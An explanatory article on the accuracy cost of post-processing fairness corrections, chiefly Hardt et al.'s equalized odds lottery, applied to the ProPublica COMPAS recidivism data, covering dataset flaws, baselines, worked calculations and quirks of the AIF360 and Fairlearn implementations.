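# The accuracy cost of equalized odds, reject option and counterfactual averaging on the COMPAS recidivism data

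## Risk scores, unequal error rates and corrections made after training

A risk assessment instrument is a questionnaire or computer program that estimates how likely a person is to offend again. American courts use such instruments in decisions on bail and parole and, in some states, in sentencing. One of the most popular is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), sold by Northpointe, a company now called Equivant. In Broward County, Florida, most people who enter the county jail answer the COMPAS questionnaire, and the software turns their answers into several scores, including one that rates the risk of recidivism from 1 to 10. Northpointe calls 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county uses the result mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

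Any risk score makes errors, and these can affect one group more than another. Changing some of the model's outputs after training can shift the errors without rebuilding the model, but it usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The reported loss depends on the correction, the data and how carefully the loss was measured. Much of the research on this question uses a single set of records, which journalists collected in Broward County.

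### The dispute over COMPAS

The journalists, who worked for the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, obtained two years of COMPAS scores from the county sheriff through a public records request. They then searched the county's criminal records to see who had a new arrest within two years of being scored. "Recidivism" in the COMPAS data means only such an arrest, which is an imperfect measure of new crime because police sometimes arrest people who did nothing and many offences never lead to an arrest. The files also have faults, including an important error in the two-year samples that Barenstein (2019) identified in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*.

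ProPublica published its COMPAS story in May 2016 and gave the method and counts in a companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The analysis treated every score above "low" as a prediction of re-arrest. Among defendants with no new arrest, 44.85% of Black defendants and 23.45% of white defendants had scored above low. Among those who did have a new arrest, 27.99% of Black defendants and 47.72% of white defendants had scored low. ProPublica concluded that the instrument was biased against Black defendants.

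Northpointe replied that a high score meant much the same thing for Black and white defendants. Among defendants who scored above low, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again within two years. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the finding of racial bias outright on that basis. Both percentages also appear in ProPublica's own article.

ProPublica mostly defended its analysis successfully in the later arguments over details. Northpointe objected that grouping medium scores with high ones inflated the false alarms. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the gap widens with a stricter cutoff. If only scores of 8 to 10 count as high risk, Black defendants with no new arrest were three times as likely as white ones to be classed as high risk. ProPublica also pointed to a regression in which Black defendants were 45% more likely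 to get a higher score than white defendants of the same sex, age group, criminal history and later record of re-arrest. But that regression, like ProPublica's original analysis, compares scores among people with the same outcome, while Northpointe was comparing outcomes among people with the same score.

In ProPublica's own counts, 63% of Black defendants with a higher score reoffended, compared with 59% of white defendants with one. ProPublica wrongly argued the reverse because the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate is higher for white defendants (2.23 against 1.61). That ratio measures how much a higher score should raise the estimated chance of reoffending, but the estimate for Black defendants is already higher before the score is considered.

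### The measures, and which way the signs run

A model's *score* is the probability of re-arrest it assigns to a person, say 0.62. (COMPAS's own score, from 1 to 10, is a ranking rather than a probability.) A *threshold* turns the score into a *label*. With a threshold of 0.5, a person at 0.62 gets the label "high risk" and a person at 0.41 gets "low risk". ProPublica in effect put the threshold between 4 and 5 on the COMPAS scale, and its counts give the following rates.

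| Measure | Definition | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group with a new arrest within two years | 51.43% | 39.36% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of people without a new arrest who got a high-risk label | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | Share of people with a new arrest who got a high-risk label | 72.01% | 52.28% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of high-risk labels that proved right | 62.97% | 59.13% |
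| Accuracy | Share of all labels, high and low, that proved right | 63.83% | 66.99% |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of TPR and (1 − FPR) | 63.58% | 64.41% |

The false negative rate, which ProPublica reported, is 1 − TPR. *Equalized odds* requires that FPR and TPR each be the same in both groups. At this threshold, COMPAS's FPR and TPR each differ between the groups by about 20 percentage points.

Accuracy and balanced accuracy are close here because re-arrest is nearly as common as no re-arrest, but they can differ widely. A rule that labeled every white defendant low-risk would have an accuracy of 60.64%, only about six points below COMPAS, but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing. The *accuracy cost* of a correction is the accuracy of the uncorrected model minus that of the corrected one, in percentage points, so a fall from 66% to 62% is an accuracy cost of 4.

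"Accurate" can refer to different measures, so it helps to check which one a writer means. ProPublica's article reports that 61% of predictions of recidivism were correct, which is the PPV for all defendants together; the accuracy, from the same counts, is 65%. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, reports that the state's prison department expects a new classification system to make predictions of violence about 30% more accurate, and that its announcement did not explain the calculation. If accuracy started at 65%, that could mean a rise to 84.5% (30% higher accuracy) or 75.5% (30% fewer errors), or the figure could refer to another measure.

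Two further measures compare the groups directly, and both can be positive or negative. Their sign follows the convention of AIF360, an open-source library of fairness metrics and corrections, which subtracts the privileged group's value from the unprivileged group's. For the COMPAS data, AIF360 treats "no re-arrest" as the favourable label and white defendants as the privileged group, so a negative number means that Black defendants get the favourable label less often.

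The *demographic parity difference* (DPD) is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable label, regardless of what they later did. By ProPublica's counts, 41.18% of Black defendants and 65.20% of white defendants got a low score, so the DPD is −0.240.

The *average odds difference* (AOD) is the mean of the gaps in FPR and TPR. In the library, "positive" means favourable, so a "true positive" is a person with no new arrest and a low-risk label. Among people without a new arrest, 55.15% of Black and 76.55% of white defendants got the low-risk label, a gap of −0.214. Among people with a new arrest, 27.99% of Black and 47.72% of white defendants got that label, a gap of −0.197. The mean is −0.206. Counting high risk as the positive label would give +0.206 from the same data.

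The AOD averages signed gaps, so the two gaps can cancel. A model with a gap of +0.10 on one rate and −0.10 on the other has an AOD of zero but violates equalized odds. The library's documentation describes zero as a sign of equal odds, which is true only of a separate version that averages the absolute gaps. Papers also mix up the two versions. *CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026), which proposes counterfactual averaging, defines both AOD and DPD with absolute values but reports many negative values in its tables, so its numbers have to be read as signed.

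### Why the two sides wanted incompatible things

ProPublica asked for equal error rates and Northpointe for equal predictive value. No risk score that produces false positives can satisfy both when base rates differ between groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) shows this in one line of algebra.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. Then pN of them have a new arrest, and TPR × pN of those carry a high-risk label. PPV is the share of high-risk labels that prove right, so for every right one there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which makes TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives in all. Divide by the (1 − p)N people who had no new arrest:

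FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, the only term on the right that differs between them is p/(1 − p), so their false positive rates must differ by the ratio of those odds. In the COMPAS data the odds are 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If both groups had the PPV and TPR that COMPAS has for all defendants together, 61.4% and 62.6%, their false positive rates would be about 42% and 26%. A large part of the gap that ProPublica found would therefore appear with any instrument that met Northpointe's standard at this level of accuracy.

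Equalizing the error rates would violate Northpointe's standard. If both groups had the overall error rates (a TPR of 62.6% and an FPR of 32.3%), a high-risk label would be correct for 67% of the Black defendants who received it and 56% of the white defendants who did. A judge who read the label the same way for everyone would then overestimate the risk of the white defendants labeled high-risk relative to the Black defendants with the same label.

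The result is usually stated with an exception for perfect prediction, but it is enough that no high-risk label is ever wrong, because PPV is then 1 and the FPR is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates. No instrument for predicting re-arrest comes close to meeting that condition. Moving the threshold does not help either. In the longer version of the same paper, Chouldechova (2017) examined each cutoff on the COMPAS scale and found that predictive value was roughly equal between the groups for cutoffs of 4 and up, while error rates were unequal across the whole range.

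Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. The share of a group labeled high-risk is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If TPR and FPR are equal across groups, the difference between the groups' shares is the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR). This is zero only if the base rates match or TPR equals FPR, in which case the model is guessing. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) derives this result graphically and recommends examining base rates before imposing parity. If both groups had the overall COMPAS error rates, the demographic parity difference (DPD) would shrink from −0.240 to about −0.037. A small negative DPD after an equalized odds correction therefore follows from the difference in base rates and does not indicate that the correction failed.

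None of this determines which standard a court should choose. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and how much error rates matter depends on what follows from a label. If a high-risk label means detention and a low-risk label means release, then among people who would have had no new arrest, the gap between the groups in the chance of detention equals the gap in FPR, which is 21 percentage points on ProPublica's counts. The same gap would be much less objectionable if the label led to drug treatment or help with housing instead.

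### Where a correction can go

Arévalo and Oliva give the standard division of methods for making errors or labels more equal: changing the training data, changing the learning algorithm or its objective, and adjusting the predictions of a finished model, which is called *post-processing*. The first two are attractive in principle because a model trained under a fairness constraint can change everything it does to meet that constraint, while post-processing can only work with the scores the model produces.

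A court or an agency often has no such choice, because it did not build the model. COMPAS draws on 137 questions, and ProPublica reported that Northpointe described the basics of its formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary. A county without access to the model cannot retrain it, but it does have the scores it receives and its own arrest records, which are enough for some corrections. Outside suppliers remain common. Michigan's new system comes from Recidiviz, a non-profit technology organisation, and the Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) include one on AI classification tools in state prisons, built on a framework for agencies that procure and deploy AI. An agency that works closely with its supplier may be able to ask for changes at an earlier stage.

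There are many post-processing methods. Three of them have results on the COMPAS data from the same models and under the same test conditions, which makes their costs comparable:

- The equalized odds correction changes labels at different rates in each group until FPR and TPR match across groups.
- Reject option classification takes the people whose scores lie close to the threshold, where the model is least sure, and relabels them by race in favour of the disadvantaged group.
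- Counterfactual averaging runs the model twice on each person, once with the race input set to each value, and uses the mean of the two scores.

The equalized odds correction and the reject option both require each defendant's race at the moment of decision, and treat people differently because of it. Counterfactual averaging can be applied without the defendant's actual race, but it requires a model that takes race as an input and a supplier who will let the buyer run it with race set to both values in turn.

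## Preparing the COMPAS data and a baseline

Two teams can apply the same correction to "the COMPAS data" and report different losses in accuracy because they started from different rows. ProPublica began with everyone who received a COMPAS score in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and the file then shrank in stages. The table combines ProPublica's account of these stages with Barenstein's, which traces the steps ProPublica did not describe.

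| Stage | People left | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a score | 18,610 | |
| Pretrial defendants | 11,757 | People who got their score at parole, probation or another stage |
| Usable case records | 10,331 | The 756 people with the highest ID numbers, for no known reason, and 670 others without case or arrest information |
| Two-year file | 7,214 | 3,115 people with no new arrest and less than two years of observation outside jail or prison; 2 people without a score category |
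| ProPublica's filter | 6,172 | Mostly people with no arrest or charge within 30 days of their COMPAS screening |
| Black and white defendants only | 5,278 | 894 people in other racial categories |

ProPublica used the 7,214-person file for its error rates and the 6,172-person file for its regressions. The filter between them has four conditions, but two (a usable case record and a score category) remove nobody, because ProPublica had already dropped those people. A third removes ordinary traffic offences. The 30-day condition accounts for nearly all the removals, and ProPublica added it because it could not otherwise tell which criminal case a score belonged to. A correction that needs only the score, race and outcome can therefore use the larger file, while a model that takes the current charge as an input has more reason to use the smaller one.

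Most toolkits load the smaller, filtered version. AIF360 and the R package mlr3fairness both apply ProPublica's filter by default, but mlr3fairness's documentation states three of the conditions backwards, and following it literally would remove almost everyone from the data. Lale, a Python library, describes its 6,172 rows as the data "without preprocessing", although they have already been filtered. OpenML, a public repository of datasets, has a version built from a different ProPublica file, made for studying violent re-arrest.

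The coding of race matters more than these differences in size. By default, AIF360's older loader divides people into "Caucasian" and "Not Caucasian", so the unprivileged group includes Hispanic, Asian and Native American defendants as well as Black ones. On ProPublica's counts for the 7,214 defendants, this coding shrinks the DPD of COMPAS's labels from −0.240 to −0.169 and the AOD from −0.206 to −0.145. That leaves about 30% less disparity to remove. AIF360's newer loader has an option, `binary_race`, that keeps only Black and white defendants.

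The data also has two outcome columns that are easy to confuse. The column `two_year_recid` marks a new arrest within two years, and `is_recid` marks any new arrest before ProPublica stopped collecting records, which adds 220 people. Responsibly, another Python toolkit, uses `is_recid` as its target. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* reports 3,471 people with "2-year recidivism" among the 7,214, but that is the `is_recid` count, and the two-year count is 3,251.

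### The people kept past the cutoff

The error Barenstein found arose when ProPublica cut the data from 10,331 people to 7,214. ProPublica's arrest records end on 1 April 2016, so only people screened before April 2014 have two years of follow-up. ProPublica kept anyone who had two years of observation or a new arrest within two years. This rule dropped someone screened in September 2014 who was not arrested again, but kept someone screened the same day who was arrested that December.

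The file contains 998 people with screening dates after the cutoff, and every one of them has a new arrest. The pattern is plain once the data are in date order. In each quarter up to March 2014, between 35% and 38% of people had a new arrest within two years, and in each later quarter the figure is 99% or 100%. (A modeller who leaves the screening date among the inputs will get excellent accuracy for this reason alone.)

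Barenstein deleted the 998 people, which leaves 6,216 and lowers the re-arrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The exact cutoff hardly matters, since a date in mid-January 2014, which allows for time spent in custody, gives 36.3%. The re-arrest rate falls to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. Readers cannot tell from a rounded sample size whether a paper used the corrected file or the filtered one, because the two contain 6,216 and 6,172 people, or 5,271 and 5,278 when limited to Black and white defendants.

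ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction. The false positive rate stays the same because the deletion removes only people who were re-arrested. The true positive rate barely changes because the 998 people removed had similar scores to the other re-arrested people. Of those removed, 62% scored above low, compared with 63% of the rest. Predictive value, the share of high-risk labels that prove correct, falls from 61% to 52% in the corrected file.

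Other errors remain after this repair. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found wrong matches in 3.75% (±1.8 percentage points) of a random sample of 400 cases. At that rate, about 270 of the 7,214 people have a criminal history or outcome that may belong partly to somebody else. Some of those outcomes will be right by chance, but the rest are noise that no model could predict. ProPublica also calculated age, one of the two most useful inputs in these data, as of April 2016 instead of the screening date. Barenstein estimates that this made some people up to two years older in the file than they were at screening.

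### Whether to use the data at all

In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers should stop using COMPAS as a generic test for fairness methods. They note that arrests are not the same as crimes, and that outcomes exist only for people who were released, because nobody can observe whether a detained person would have been rearrested while free. Racial differences in bail decisions therefore affect who is in the data. Records of race in criminal justice data are also unreliable. Finally, the two-year follow-up includes many arrests from after the original case closed, although pretrial instruments are supposed to predict only what happens before then.

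Bao and colleagues also object that researchers use datasets out of habit. An influential paper uses a dataset, later papers repeat the experiment to compare results, and soon an author who leaves it out risks rejection. Most of the people involved can do this without knowing much about bail. One member of the team had several times reviewed papers that treated a high-risk label as the outcome a defendant would want, because the file codes it as "positive". The team would prefer well-designed simulations for testing methods, and collaboration with criminal justice researchers for anything meant to affect courts.

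*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges these objections but gives a reasonable, though limited, justification for using COMPAS. The paper improves on a method whose earlier results were on COMPAS, and it presents the new results only as a technical comparison. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field's data, says the dataset was extremely useful for drawing attention to the subject but has several limitations as an all-purpose benchmark.

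If two corrections are tested on the same rows, outcome column and coding of race, a difference in the accuracy lost is evidence about the corrections themselves, although errors that fall unevenly by race could still favour one over the other. Comparing figures from papers that used different versions of the data gives much weaker evidence. Neither comparison can show how many correct decisions a county would lose, since the data doesn't cover that county's defendants, judges and police.

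### How accurate the uncorrected models are

COMPAS correctly classifies 4,716 of the 7,214 people, or 65.4%. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked whether it needed its 137 inputs to reach this accuracy. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, they trained a logistic regression on seven facts about each defendant. This model adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, and it was right 66.6% of the time. A second version that used only age and the number of previous convictions was right 66.8% of the time.

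More recent work has found similar accuracy. Farič and Bratko (2025), in *Machine bias*, trained several simple models on the 6,150 Black and white defendants in the published two-year file, using 80% for training and 20% for testing, and repeated this ten times. A logistic regression with six inputs reached 67.2% accuracy, or 67.1% with race added. With only age and prior offences, logistic regression reached 66.5% and a small decision tree reached 66.8%. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got 68% from a logistic regression on a sample of 1,000 defendants, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

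Farič and Bratko conclude that prediction is difficult because of the problem and the data more than the choice of model. That seems right for these records, but it is less clear that re-arrest is inherently this hard to predict, because the simple models all use the same few columns. COMPAS had many more inputs and did no better, which is some evidence for their view, but only from one commercial questionnaire.

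Models with the same accuracy can make very different errors. Dressel and Farid's seven-input model and Farič and Bratko's six-input model differ by less than one point in overall accuracy. The seven-input model had false positive rates of 42.9% for Black defendants and 25.3% for white defendants, while the six-input model had rates of 29.0% and 15.1%. But the six-input model missed 61.7% of the white defendants who went on to have a new arrest, compared with 47.3% for the seven-input model. A baseline needs error rates by group as well as accuracy, because a correction would start from a false positive gap of about 18 points with the seven-input model and 14 with the six-input model.

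### The margin over always guessing "no"

Predicting "no re-arrest" for everyone requires no information about the defendants. On the published file, this baseline is right for 3,963 of 7,214 people, or 54.9%. On Barenstein's corrected file, it is right for the same 3,963 people out of 6,216, or 63.8%. COMPAS's accuracy hardly changes, from 65.4% to 65.8%, so its advantage over the baseline falls from about 10.5 percentage points to about 2.

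In both files, COMPAS labels 1,282 people high risk who have no new arrest, and the constant guess gets these people right. The constant guess is wrong about the people whom COMPAS labels high risk and who do have a new arrest, who number 2,035 in the published file and 1,412 in the corrected file. COMPAS's net gain over the constant guess is therefore 753 correct labels in the published file and 130 in the corrected file.

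| People and outcome | Predictor | Accuracy | Always "no" | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published file, 7,214 people | COMPAS | 65.4% | 54.9% | 10.4 |
| Corrected file, 6,216 people | COMPAS | 65.8% | 63.8% | 2.1 |
| Published file, 6,150 Black and white defendants | Six-input logistic regression (Farič and Bratko) | 67.2% | 53.4% | 13.8 |
| Sample of 1,000 people, violent re-arrest only | COMPAS (Lin and colleagues) | 89% | 89% | About 0 |

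(The first three margins come from unrounded figures.)

This margin is the natural scale for judging a loss of accuracy. A fairness correction that lowers accuracy by 2 points removes about a fifth of what COMPAS adds to the constant guess on the published file, and nearly all of it on the corrected file. The loss looks trivial against 65.4% only because the constant guess already achieves most of that accuracy. Anyone reporting a loss should therefore include the accuracy of the constant guess on the same test data, which takes one line of code to compute.

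The comparison can also produce absurd results because it relies on accuracy. In the corrected file, only 49% of the high-risk labels on white defendants prove right, so COMPAS is slightly less accurate for them than the constant guess of low risk, which is right for 70%. Relabelling every white defendant as low risk would therefore raise accuracy while making the racial disparity far worse.

The scores can still be useful even when the margin is small. The constant guess cannot rank people by risk, and COMPAS beats it by about 15 points in balanced accuracy on both versions of the file. A stricter threshold might also suit the lower re-arrest rate better and widen the margin. Plain accuracy can miss improvements in ranking, as Lin and colleagues found with data from another risk instrument, where few people had an estimated risk above 50%. Giving their model ten more facts about each person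 improved its ranking of people by risk but barely improved its accuracy, because the best yes-or-no prediction was still "no" for almost everyone.

### Training, fitting and test data

An ordinary experiment splits the data into one part to train the model and another to test it, as Farič and Bratko did. A correction usually needs a third part because it has its own settings to learn. The equalized odds correction needs an estimate of each group's error rates to determine how many labels to change, and the reject option needs a width for the band of uncertain cases.

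With the 5,278 Black and white defendants, a 60/20/20 split would work as follows:

1. Train the model on about 3,170 people.
2. Run the finished model on about 1,055 others, and use their scores, races and outcomes to fit the correction.
3. Apply the model with and without the correction to the last 1,055 or so, and take the difference in accuracy as the cost.

A county that only wants to correct COMPAS's scores can skip the first step. Anyone who uses ProPublica's larger files should also keep all of a person's records in the same part of the split, because Barenstein found 688 people with more than one screening date.

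Fitting the correction on the training data is a mistake because a model's error rates tend to be lower there than on new people, so the correction adjusts for the wrong rates. The harm is probably slight for a logistic regression with two inputs, but it can be serious for a large set of decision trees, which can partly memorise its training data.

Fitting on the test data is worse because it biases the test results. The equalized odds correction can match error rates only among the people it is fitted on. If those are the test people, the measured gap will be zero however badly the correction would do on anyone else. The measured loss of accuracy also tends to be too small, because the procedure picks the changes that reduce accuracy least for those people, including some that do so only by chance. Trying ten band widths for the reject option and reporting the one with the best test result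 also makes the method look better than it is, even if each was fitted properly.

At the base rates in the published file, a part of 1,055 people contains roughly 310 Black and 255 white defendants without a new arrest. If a correction sets both groups' false positive rates to 32% in a fitting part of that size, chance alone will give the gap between those rates in a separate test part a standard deviation of 5 to 6 percentage points. Testing the correction on the same people used to fit it would hide this variation and show no gap.

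## Correcting labels to equalized odds

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) named equalized odds and showed how to impose it on a trained model. Fitting the correction requires a sample of past defendants that records each person's label, race and whether they were arrested again. Applying it to a new defendant requires only their label and race.

### Four probabilities

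The corrected label depends on the old label, the defendant's group and chance. Two labels and two groups make four kinds of defendant, so four numbers describe the whole rule. Each number is the probability that a defendant of one of these kinds has a high-risk label after the correction.

Within one group, call the chance that a high-risk label stays high "keep", and the chance that a low-risk label becomes high "raise". The group's new error rates are then:

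new FPR = keep × FPR + raise × (1 − FPR)

new TPR = keep × TPR + raise × (1 − TPR)

The same two probabilities appear in both lines because the lottery depends only on a person's label and group. If it lowers 10% of the high-risk labels on Black defendants, it lowers, on average, 10% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones.

Both formulas are linear in "keep" and "raise", and so is the expected number of wrong labels. Requiring the two groups to have the same new FPR and the same new TPR adds two linear equations. The task is to choose four numbers between 0 and 1, a "keep" and a "raise" for each group, that satisfy both equations and minimize the expected number of wrong labels. This is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. The user can also weight false positives more heavily than missed re-arrests, or the reverse.

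Without randomness, a rule can do only four things to a group's labels: leave them alone, swap them all, make them all high or make them all low. When two groups start with different error rates, usually the only way to make those rates match without randomness is to give everyone the same label.

Because the correction uses so little information, it treats two situations identically whenever they produce the same statistics for label, group and outcome. Hardt and colleagues describe such a pair. In one, the score relies on a proxy for group membership, such as the language a person speaks at home. In the other, it relies on something that affects the outcome and happens to differ between groups, such as wealth when the outcome is repaying a loan. Most people would object more to the first score, but a county cannot determine from ProPublica's counts which situation it is in.

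### The region each group can reach

The solution is easiest to see on a graph with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical one. A perfect model is in the top left corner, with no false positives and every re-arrest correctly predicted. Labelling everyone low gives the bottom left corner (0, 0), and labelling everyone high gives the top right corner (1, 1). Random guessing gives a point on the diagonal between those two corners.

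COMPAS's labels put Black defendants at (0.448, 0.720) and white defendants at (0.235, 0.523). Varying "keep" and "raise" can move each group to exactly the points in a parallelogram whose corners are (0, 0), (1, 1), the group's starting point, and the point that results from swapping every label.

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same FPR and TPR, so their shared point must lie in both parallelograms. Neither group's current point does. At the white group's FPR of 0.235, the highest TPR Black defendants can reach is 0.377, below the white group's 0.523. At the Black group's FPR of 0.448, the highest TPR white defendants can reach is 0.656, below the Black group's 0.720.

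The upper edge of the overlap starts at (0, 0) and follows the edge of the Black group's region, along which the lottery turns that group's high-risk labels into low-risk ones. This edge meets the edge of the white group's region at an FPR of 0.383 and a TPR of 0.616. The overlap then follows the white group's edge, along which the lottery turns low-risk labels into high-risk ones, until it reaches (1, 1).

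The re-arrest rate determines whether the crossing is the most accurate point. Moving up and to the right along the edge catches more re-arrests but adds false positives. With a re-arrest rate p, the move increases accuracy only if TPR rises by more than (1 − p)/p for each unit of FPR. Among ProPublica's 6,150 Black and white defendants, p is 46.6%, so the required slope is 1.15. The edge has a slope of 1.61 before the crossing and 0.62 after it, so accuracy rises up to the crossing and then falls.

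### The correction on ProPublica's counts

Starting from ProPublica's counts, the lottery reaches the crossing by giving a low label to 14.5% of the Black defendants labelled high, and a high label to 19.4% of the white defendants labelled low. All other labels stay the same. The expected counts, rounded to whole people, are as follows.

| Group and outcome | Low before | High before | Low after | High after |
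|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,107 | 688 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 731 | 1,170 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 918 | 570 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 371 | 595 |

The correction changes the labels of about 627 of the 6,150 people, 316 of them Black and 311 white. Accuracy falls by 3.5 points, from 65.1% to 61.6%. Always guessing "no re-arrest" is right for 53.4% of these people, so the correction removes about 30% of COMPAS's advantage over that guess.

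The correction lowers accuracy because it moves people at random out of a label that was more often right than wrong. Of the 316 Black defendants moved from high to low, about 199 are later arrested again, so their labels become wrong, while the other 117 labels become right. Of the 311 white defendants moved from low to high, about 221 labels become wrong and 90 become right. Accuracy falls from 67.0% to 61.6% for white defendants and from 63.8% to 61.6% for Black defendants.

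The correction also increases the total number of people wrongly labelled high risk from 1,154 to about 1,258, with 117 fewer false alarms among Black defendants and 221 more among white defendants. Someone who supports equalized odds because false alarms lead to needless detention might well hesitate to use this correction. It also increases missed re-arrests by about 109.

The corrected label also fails Northpointe's standard of equal predictive value. A high-risk label on a Black defendant is still right 63% of the time, because the lottery removes right and wrong labels at the same rate. For white defendants, the figure falls from 59% to 51%.

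A county might choose to reduce the gaps without eliminating them. If it allowed FPR and TPR to differ between groups by up to 5 points each, the best lottery would change 10.3% of Black defendants' high-risk labels to low-risk and 15.4% of white defendants' low-risk labels to high-risk. Accuracy would fall by about 2.6 points instead of 3.5. Each additional point of permitted gap would keep about 10 more labels correct, until the gaps reached their original COMPAS levels.

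### With a lower re-arrest rate

These figures use the published file, which includes too many people who were re-arrested. In the file that Barenstein corrected, the re-arrest rate for Black and white defendants together is about 37.7%. Holding COMPAS's error rates fixed makes it simple to repeat the calculation at that rate. This is a close approximation, because the error rate that changes most, the share of re-arrests missed among white defendants, rises only from 47.7% to 48.8%.

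The overlapping region is then the same as before, but the most accurate point in it is different. At a re-arrest rate of 37.7%, catching more re-arrests improves accuracy only if the slope of the region's edge exceeds 1.65, and the steepest part of the edge has a slope of 1.61. The most accurate rule of this kind is therefore at (0, 0), where everyone is labeled low risk.

| Rule, at a re-arrest rate of 37.7% | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
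|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, uncorrected | 65.1% | 65% |
| Lottery at the crossing | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Everyone low risk | 62.3% | 50% |

Giving everyone the same label satisfies equalized odds, since both rates are zero in both groups, but the instrument then no longer distinguishes between defendants. A county that asked only for equal error rates and the highest accuracy would get this result.

The switch happens at a re-arrest rate of 38.4%. This threshold depends only on the ratio of TPR to FPR for Black defendants, so the small change in the white group's miss rate doesn't affect it. But the re-arrest rate of 37.7% is only 0.7 points below the threshold, and its sampling error alone is about that large. The corrected data therefore show that the lottery is about as accurate as a constant guess, though they don't prove it useless.

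A small change in how the county weighs the two errors can reverse the result. If a missed re-arrest counts as 3% worse than a false positive, the crossing is best again. If a false positive counts as more than 1.4 times as bad as a missed re-arrest, labelling everyone low is best even on the published file. Many people would give needless detention a higher weight than that. Plain accuracy weighs the two errors equally, and a county that uses it should at least have decided that they are equally bad.

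### How AIF360 does it

AIF360 implements the correction in IBM's *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018), which adapts earlier code by Geoff Pleiss. The fitting step uses true and predicted labels, not scores, so a user with COMPAS scores from 1 to 10 must first reduce them to "low" and "high", which discards the differences within each category.

The code also maximises something other than accuracy. For each group it takes the new FPR minus the new TPR, adds the two differences together and minimises the sum, without weighting by group size or re-arrest rate. Since the constraints make the rates equal across groups, this amounts to maximising balanced accuracy. (Balanced accuracy is the same whichever label counts as positive.)

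On the published counts, maximising plain accuracy and maximising balanced accuracy, as AIF360 does, both lead to the crossing. At the corrected re-arrest rate, the two objectives give different results. AIF360 keeps the lottery, which is 61.6% accurate, although labelling everyone low would be 62.3% accurate. Anyone who runs AIF360 on the corrected file and gets a model less accurate than a constant guess has therefore not necessarily made a mistake. Balanced accuracy is arguably the better objective for a tool meant to distinguish between people, but a report that gives the loss in plain accuracy should mention that the software was maximising balanced accuracy.

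The code runs its lottery on a whole batch rather than drawing separately for each defendant. It shuffles everyone in the batch who has a given label and group, multiplies their number by the fitted share, rounds down and changes that many labels. The share for Black defendants labelled high is 14.5%, so the code changes none of their labels unless the batch includes at least seven of them. For white defendants labelled low, the share is 19.4% and the minimum is six. A county that ran the code on each person at booking would therefore change no labels, and its error rates would stay as unequal as before. Drawing a random number for each person would fix the problem, but a test on a large batch would never reveal it.

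The draw also differs between runs unless the user fixes the random seed. The error rates stay nearly the same, but different people receive the changed labels.

### Using scores instead of labels

A lottery on labels treats all high-risk defendants of one race alike. In the worked example, a Black defendant with a COMPAS score of 10 is as likely to be relabeled low-risk as one with a score of 5. Relabeling people near the threshold would make more sense, because their labels are the least certain.

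Hardt and colleagues give a second version that does this by setting a separate score threshold for each group. As the threshold moves from high to low, a group's FPR and TPR trace an ROC curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A rule that chooses at random between two thresholds can also reach any point on the straight line between their points on the curve. The region available to each group is then the area between the diagonal and the curve, with any dents in the curve filled in by such lines.

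The upper half of the parallelogram from the label version lies inside this region, because the label version uses only one point of the curve. The score version can always copy the label version, so it can never do worse on the data used to fit it. If the curve bulges well above the two straight edges, the score version can do much better. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention* (2025) still relies on the same geometry.

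The best common point again lies on the upper edge of the overlap, which at each FPR is the lower of the two curves. The group for which the model predicts worse therefore limits the result for both groups. Hardt and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the model's builder can improve the corrected result only by predicting better for that group.

Fairlearn, another open-source Python library, implements this version as ThresholdOptimizer. If one group's curve lies above the common point, thresholds alone cannot reach it. The software then ignores the score for a share of that group and assigns their labels at random, with a fixed probability. Fairlearn's guide warns that this is what philosophers call "leveling down", since it makes predictions worse for one group without making them better for the other.

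An example on the COMPAS data appears in *Fairness-Aware Classification*, an online tutorial. It trains a logistic regression on six inputs (age, sex, prior charges and three counts of juvenile offences) for the 5,278 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's filtered file, with 70% of them in the training part. The fitted rule works like this:

- For white defendants, the threshold is almost always 0.48.
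- For Black defendants, the threshold is 0.59 two-thirds of the time and 0.53 one-third of the time.
- For 16% of Black defendants, chosen at random, the software ignores the score and assigns a high-risk label with a probability of 17.5%.

That 17.5% is also the rule's target false positive rate for both groups. Ignoring the scores of some Black defendants therefore leaves their group's false positive rate unchanged and only lowers its true positive rate, from roughly 50% to 45%. This step makes the two groups' rates match but has no other benefit for anyone.

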